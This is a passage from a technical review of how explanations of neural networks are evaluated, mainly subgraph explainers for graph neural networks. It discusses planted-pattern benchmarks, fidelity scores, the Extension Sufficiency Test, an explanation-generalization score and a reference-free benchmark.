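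Researchers don't routinely check for such problems. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain neural networks. They found that evaluation practices varied widely and that few studies tested explanations on people. They recommend reporting faithfulness alongside accuracy.

#### Reasoning written as sentences

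A model can also describe its reasoning about a picture in ordinary sentences. Xue and colleagues' argument gives less support to these descriptions because no interpreter executes them. Mättas, Järv and Tammet make a similar distinction in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*. They count a program or query as neurosymbolic evidence if something executes or checks it, but they exclude reasoning in ordinary language unless it produces such a program or query.

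The three scores for programs have counterparts for written chains. Comparing a chain with one reference would again penalize a model that started with the apple instead of the table, and comparing answers would again reward lucky guesses. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues describe a text-only question that asks for the city in the Orange Free State where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. A system can answer "Bloemfontein" by matching the words "Orange Free State", without working out who the author is.

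Checking each sentence against a scene graph would accept both routes to the apple, because the graph records facts about the picture, not a preferred order of steps. However, scene graphs are incomplete, so a true statement about an unlisted object would count as an error. A separate check would be needed to establish that the statements lead to the answer, since a chain could describe the picture accurately and still conclude that the apple is green. Even a true and valid chain can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the system reached its answer. Changing a detail in the picture, such as the color of the table, would test whether the answer depends on that detail in the way the chain implies.

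## Subgraphs that explain graph neural networks

Changing the input and seeing how the answer changes is also a common way to test explanations of *graph neural networks*, which take a graph as input. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it, such as a code for the type of atom. Each layer of the network updates every node's numbers using those of its neighbors, so after two layers they depend on everything up to two edges away. The network then predicts something about a node, an edge or the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes genetic mutations.

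The usual explanation is a *subgraph*, the part of the input that supposedly led to the prediction. For a prediction about mutations, it might be a nitro group, a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms. A program called an *explainer* typically picks the subgraph after the network is trained. Alignment is easy because the explanation and any reference are parts of the same input graph. But several subgraphs can be valid explanations, and the network may not have used the one the explainer picked.

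### Planted patterns

Researchers often test explainers on artificial graphs where a planted pattern determines the label. In *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020) built 2,000 graphs by attaching either cycles (closed loops) or cliques (groups of nodes all joined to one another) to random trees. They then trained a network to tell the two kinds of graph apart. The correct explanation consists of the edges in the planted patterns. If a graph has *x* such edges, the explainer's score is the share of its *x* top-ranked edges that belong to the planted patterns.

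The network classified 99% of the test graphs correctly, but GNNExplainer, a widely used explainer, scored only 0.43 on cycles, compared with 0.41 for random guessing. The low score alone doesn't show whether the explainer or the reference is at fault, because the network may not have used cycles. If every graph contains either a cycle or a clique, detecting cliques is enough to classify them. In a similar task, the network in *DT+GNN* (2022) learned to recognize a house-shaped pattern and treated cycles as "not houses". In the 2020 study, however, the researchers' own explainer scored 0.78 on cycles, so their network probably didn't ignore cycles completely.

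The same three researchers developed this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes the problems they raised:

- The network may treat one class as the default, using a fixed number that it adds whatever the input is. That class then has no pattern to find.
- Several patterns may each be enough for the prediction, so an explainer has no reason to return all of them.
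- A trivial method, such as returning the nearest nodes, may find the planted pattern without reflecting how the network works.
- A poorly trained network may not use the pattern, and the explainer then gets the blame.

The redundant patterns can be parts of the planted pattern itself, which is often a "house", a square with a triangle on top. Himmelhuber and colleagues (2021) found in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* that for several types of node in the house, the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole pattern. The house has six edges and the triangle has three, so an explainer that returns only the triangle gets a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, even if the triangle is enough for the network to make its prediction.

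Scores can also be too high. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained a biased network on data in which the rest of the graph often indicated which pattern was planted. A faithful explanation should have revealed this shortcut, but PGExplainer still returned mostly the planted pattern, much as it did for an unbiased network. Comparing its explanations with the planted pattern would have given it a high score even though it missed the bias.

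### Keeping or deleting the subgraph

Two tests avoid the need for a reference. An explanation is *sufficient* if the network makes the same prediction from the subgraph alone, and *necessary* if the prediction changes when someone deletes the subgraph. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give the standard scores. If p(G) is the probability that the network assigns to its original prediction when the input is G, and S is the explanation, then:

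Fid₋ = average of p(G) − p(S)

Fid₊ = average of p(G) − p(G without S)

A good explanation has a low Fid₋ and a high Fid₊. Both scores use the predictions of the network being explained. ExplaGraphs measures edge importance in a similar way but uses a separate model to make the predictions.

Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, A and B, with two bonds each. The network gives a 0.95 probability of mutations if it detects at least one nitro group and 0.05 otherwise. An annotator has marked only group A as the reference.

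| Explanation | F1 against the reference | Fid₋ (lower is better) | Fid₊ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both groups | 0.67 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A carbon ring | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Groups A and B are equally good explanations. The sufficiency test gives them the same score, but F1 doesn't. Neither group is necessary, because deleting one leaves the other in place. The explanation with both groups therefore scores higher on the necessity test, even though either group alone is a minimal support for the prediction. As with the two proofs in the library puzzle, which explanation is better depends on its purpose.

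### Inputs unlike the training data

The example assumes that the network's predictions remain reliable when most of the molecule is missing, but Zheng and colleagues object that they may not. A nitro group on its own has only two bonds, so it is unlike anything in the training data of a network trained on whole molecules. If the prediction changes, the explanation may have left out something important, or the network may be unreliable on such an unusual input.

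Faber and colleagues showed in 2020 that deleting edges can give a misleading picture of which ones matter to a graph neural network. They deleted the edges of a graph one at a time and measured the effect on a network that detects cliques. The edge with the largest effect wasn't in a clique. Deleting it split the graph in two, and the network had trained only on connected graphs.

A better explainer wouldn't solve this. When *NICE* (2026) repeated the test using the planted patterns themselves as explanations, the network's internal representation of the graph still shifted clearly. Zheng and colleagues propose versions of both scores that delete a random selection of edges instead of a whole subgraph, so that the altered graphs stay closer to the training data.

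To show that the new scores are better, Zheng and colleagues measure how closely they agree with scores based on known correct explanations. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) does the same for another pair of sufficiency and necessity scores and reports a strong positive correlation on three datasets. Such agreement is useful evidence if the network relies on the planted pattern. But doubts about that were one reason for replacing the known explanations, so agreement with them can't settle whether the new scores detect unfaithful explanations.

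### Explanations that only encode the answer

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, tested this by building networks whose explanations they knew to be unfaithful. They used *self-explainable* networks, in which an extractor picks a subgraph as the explanation and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph alone. This design does not guarantee a faithful explanation, because the extractor has access to the whole graph.

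In their example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node, and the task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor can count the colors itself, then return the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node if not. The classifier only has to learn that violet means "more blue". The network always answers correctly, but its explanation is a node that appears in every graph and has nothing to do with the task. Azzolin and colleagues prove that for five existing designs, such a solution can reach the best possible value of the training objective. The explanation can therefore mislead even when the network runs as designed, as with the visual programs whose modules didn't perform the functions they were named for.

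They then trained networks to behave this way on purpose. Alongside the usual reward for correct predictions, they rewarded the extractor for giving a relevance score of 1 to nodes they had chosen and 0 to the rest. The chosen nodes were irrelevant to the task, such as background areas in pictures of handwritten digits, or a comma and a full stop in film reviews. They tried three designs on four datasets:

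- In 11 of the 12 combinations, the explanations matched the chosen ones with an F1 of at least 92 out of 100. In the other, the F1 was 59.
- Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points compared with normally trained networks, and in some cases it rose.

Azzolin and colleagues used these networks to produce explanations that any good test of faithfulness should reject. They counted an explanation as rejected by a sufficiency test if any of up to 50 permitted changes to the rest of the graph altered the prediction. Necessity tests reject an explanation if the prediction stays the same when the explanation itself is changed. Several established tests rejected almost none of the explanations on at least one dataset: Fid₋ on the reviews, Fid₊ on the molecules, and the random-edge version of Fid₋ on the colored nodes.

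In the colored-node example, deleting edges doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes, so a test that deletes only edges never alters the prediction. Keeping only the green node also leaves the prediction unchanged. With no red or blue nodes left, blue nodes don't outnumber red ones, so the extractor returns the green node again.

### How EST works

Azzolin and colleagues propose the *Extension Sufficiency Test* (EST), which keeps the explanation R and tries any selection from the rest of the graph:

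EST(R, G) = max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of the difference between the predictions for G and G′

Suppose a graph has three blue nodes, two red nodes and one violet node, and the explanation is the violet node. EST can try a graph that keeps the violet node but drops two blue ones. Red nodes then outnumber blue ones, so the prediction changes even though the explanation is still there. EST therefore rejects the explanation.

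EST rejected at least about half of the planted fake explanations in cases where an earlier test rejected almost none, but up to about half still passed. One reason is that a program can try only a small sample of the possible graphs, since even 20 nodes outside the explanation allow more than a million selections of nodes. In one test, trying more graphs raised the share of rejections to about 65%, while the other tests leveled off at around 17% or didn't improve.

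Misleading explanations also appeared when Azzolin and colleagues trained the same three designs without manipulation, using settings that encourage small explanations. The table shows the percentage of explanations that three tests rejected and what the explanations typically highlighted.

| Data and network | Accuracy (%) | EST | Fid₋ | Random-edge Fid₋ | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
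| Colored nodes, DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 | Green and violet nodes |
| Digits, SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 | Background |
| Molecules, GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 | Single atoms |
| Reviews, DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 | Punctuation and common words |
| Digits, GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 | The digit |
| Reviews, GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | The entire graph |

EST doesn't reject everything, since it accepted nearly all the explanations that highlighted the digit. But nobody knows for certain which explanations in this table are unfaithful. The evidence for unfaithfulness is that the networks are mostly right even though the highlighted parts have little to do with the correct answer. This evidence is strong for green and violet nodes and weaker for atoms, which can carry some information about mutations. EST can also reject a faithful explanation because one of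 the altered graphs is unlike the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider deceiving users worse.

As the last row shows, an explanation that includes the entire graph always passes because nothing is left to remove. EST also can't detect superfluous parts, so researchers should report explanation size alongside EST results.

### Does the explanation help on new data?

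The tests so far ask whether an explanation is true to the network. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask whether it identifies what actually determines the label. They reason that a real cause should remain predictive when the data changes, while an accidental correlation may not. Their *Explanation-Generalization Score* works as follows:

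1. Train a network and run an explainer on it.
2. Find the connected subgraph that the explainer highlights most often, and mark every node that belongs to a copy of it.
3. Train a new network with a penalty for predictions that are sensitive to unmarked nodes.
4. Test it on data that differs from the training data, such as heavier molecules, and compare it with a network trained without the penalty.

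score = (accuracy with guidance − accuracy without) / accuracy without × 100%

If guidance raises accuracy on the new data from 70% to 73.5%, the score is 5%.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks on two artificial datasets and two collections of molecules. They first used planted patterns and expert annotations in place of an explainer's output. For one type of network, all 32 scores in their main results were positive, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%. This supports the basic idea, though the reporting method makes positive scores more likely. They divided each dataset into quarters, trained on one and reported the best result from the other three. If guidance had no effect and the three results were independent noise, the best of them would still be positive seven times out of eight.

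The results for actual explainers are harder to interpret. For molecules split by weight, most explainers had positive scores well below those of the expert annotations. On graphs with planted triangles, many scored exactly zero, which reflects how the program's second step processes explanations more than the explanations themselves. The most common subgraph was often a simple path of three nodes, which matched every part of the graph and left no node unmarked, so the new network trained without any penalty.

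Scores also depend on the type of network. For one type, expert annotations gave negative scores on two of the four splits of a molecular dataset. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to incomplete annotations or a poor fit between the network and the guidance.

A faithful explainer can also get a low score if the first network relied on an accidental correlation. The explanation would highlight that correlation, and the guidance would push the new network toward the same mistake. The score therefore depends on the quality of both the explainer and the network it explains.

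### A benchmark without references

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, take the opposite view, that an explanation should be true to the model even if the model is wrong. Their benchmark uses no reference explanations. It covers eight explainers and about two million explanations, on tasks that involve classifying nodes or edges or predicting a number for them. It has four measures:

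- *Stability* is how similar the explanations are when the explainer runs repeatedly on the same input.
- *Effective compactness* is the number of changes, made in the explainer's order of importance, that it takes to alter the prediction. It stops at 100, and lower is better.
- *Pertinence* is how often changes in the explainer's order lower the network's output more than the same number of changes in a random order.
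- *Time* is how long the explainer takes.

A change means deleting an edge or replacing the value of a node's feature, a number that describes the node, with one from an example that the network classifies differently. If a prediction changes after four deletions, and the output was lower than under a random order after three of those four, pertinence for that comparison is 0.75. The program averages pertinence over many random orders.

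The table gives results for five of the explainers on edge classification.

| Explainer | Pertinence, edges | Pertinence, features | Compactness, edges | Stability, edges | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.84 | 0.87 | 48.7 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.83 | 0.87 | 50.9 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.58 | 51.3 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.76 | 63.3 | 0.96 | 1.75 |
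| GraphMask | 0.31 | 0.31 | 82.9 | 0.80 | 12.43 |

Nerini and colleagues found no significant trade-off between pertinence and compactness, since the same two methods tend to score best on both. Some overlap is expected because both measures come from the same sequence of changes, and an ordering that lowers the output quickly will usually alter the prediction early. The trade-off between performance and time is clearer. Integrated Gradients performs only slightly better than Input×Gradient and takes far longer, so Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient for most purposes. Guided Backpropagation ranks edges well but features poorly.

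Comparing with random orders is a sensible precaution against strange inputs, because random deletions produce strange graphs too, but it can't remove the problem entirely. An explainer that ranked the edge in the clique example first would probably still do well, since deleting that edge disrupts the network's output more than most random deletions do.

Pertinence also counts ties as losses, so a score below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that an explainer is worse than random. The benchmark's guidelines still advise rejecting explanations that score below 0.5. Perfect stability is weak evidence of quality too, because it means only that the explainer gives the same output every time. An explainer that always highlighted the same irrelevant edge would be perfectly stable.

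The benchmark leaves out several prominent methods designed for graphs, including PGExplainer, because they don't handle every task, don't score both edges and features, or lack an open-source license. Input×Gradient's success therefore doesn't show that it is better than those methods. Input×Gradient also had negative Explanation-Generalization Scores on two of the four splits by molecular weight. The two studies used different data and tasks, but their results are compatible, because a method can describe a network accurately and still do poorly at identifying what causes mutations.

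### What a human reference can still add

Keep-and-delete tests can show that a prediction depends on something outside the explanation, which a comparison with a human reference can't show. In another experiment, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to give explanations very close to the human references, which would get a high F1, while relying on attributes that the explanations left out. Keep-and-delete tests also work on private data for which nobody has written references.

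A faithful explanation will pass a sufficiency test even if the network relies on the wrong pattern. For example, an explanation that exposed the shortcut in the biased network Zhao and colleagues trained would pass. Recognizing the shortcut as a mistake requires knowing which pattern should matter. Testing on shifted data can help, but only if the shortcut stops working on that data.

The reference may also be incomplete. When Faber and colleagues explained a network's predictions about which molecules cause mutations, their method highlighted the nitro group, as chemists would expect, and a nearby carbon atom next to an oxygen atom. The nitro group also appeared in a few harmless molecules, but the combination appeared only in the mutagenic examples. Scoring against the nitro group alone would treat the extra atoms as an error, though they could also reflect a coincidence in the data or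 a real chemical effect. A chemist can investigate which it is, but it makes sense to test first whether the network uses those atoms at all.
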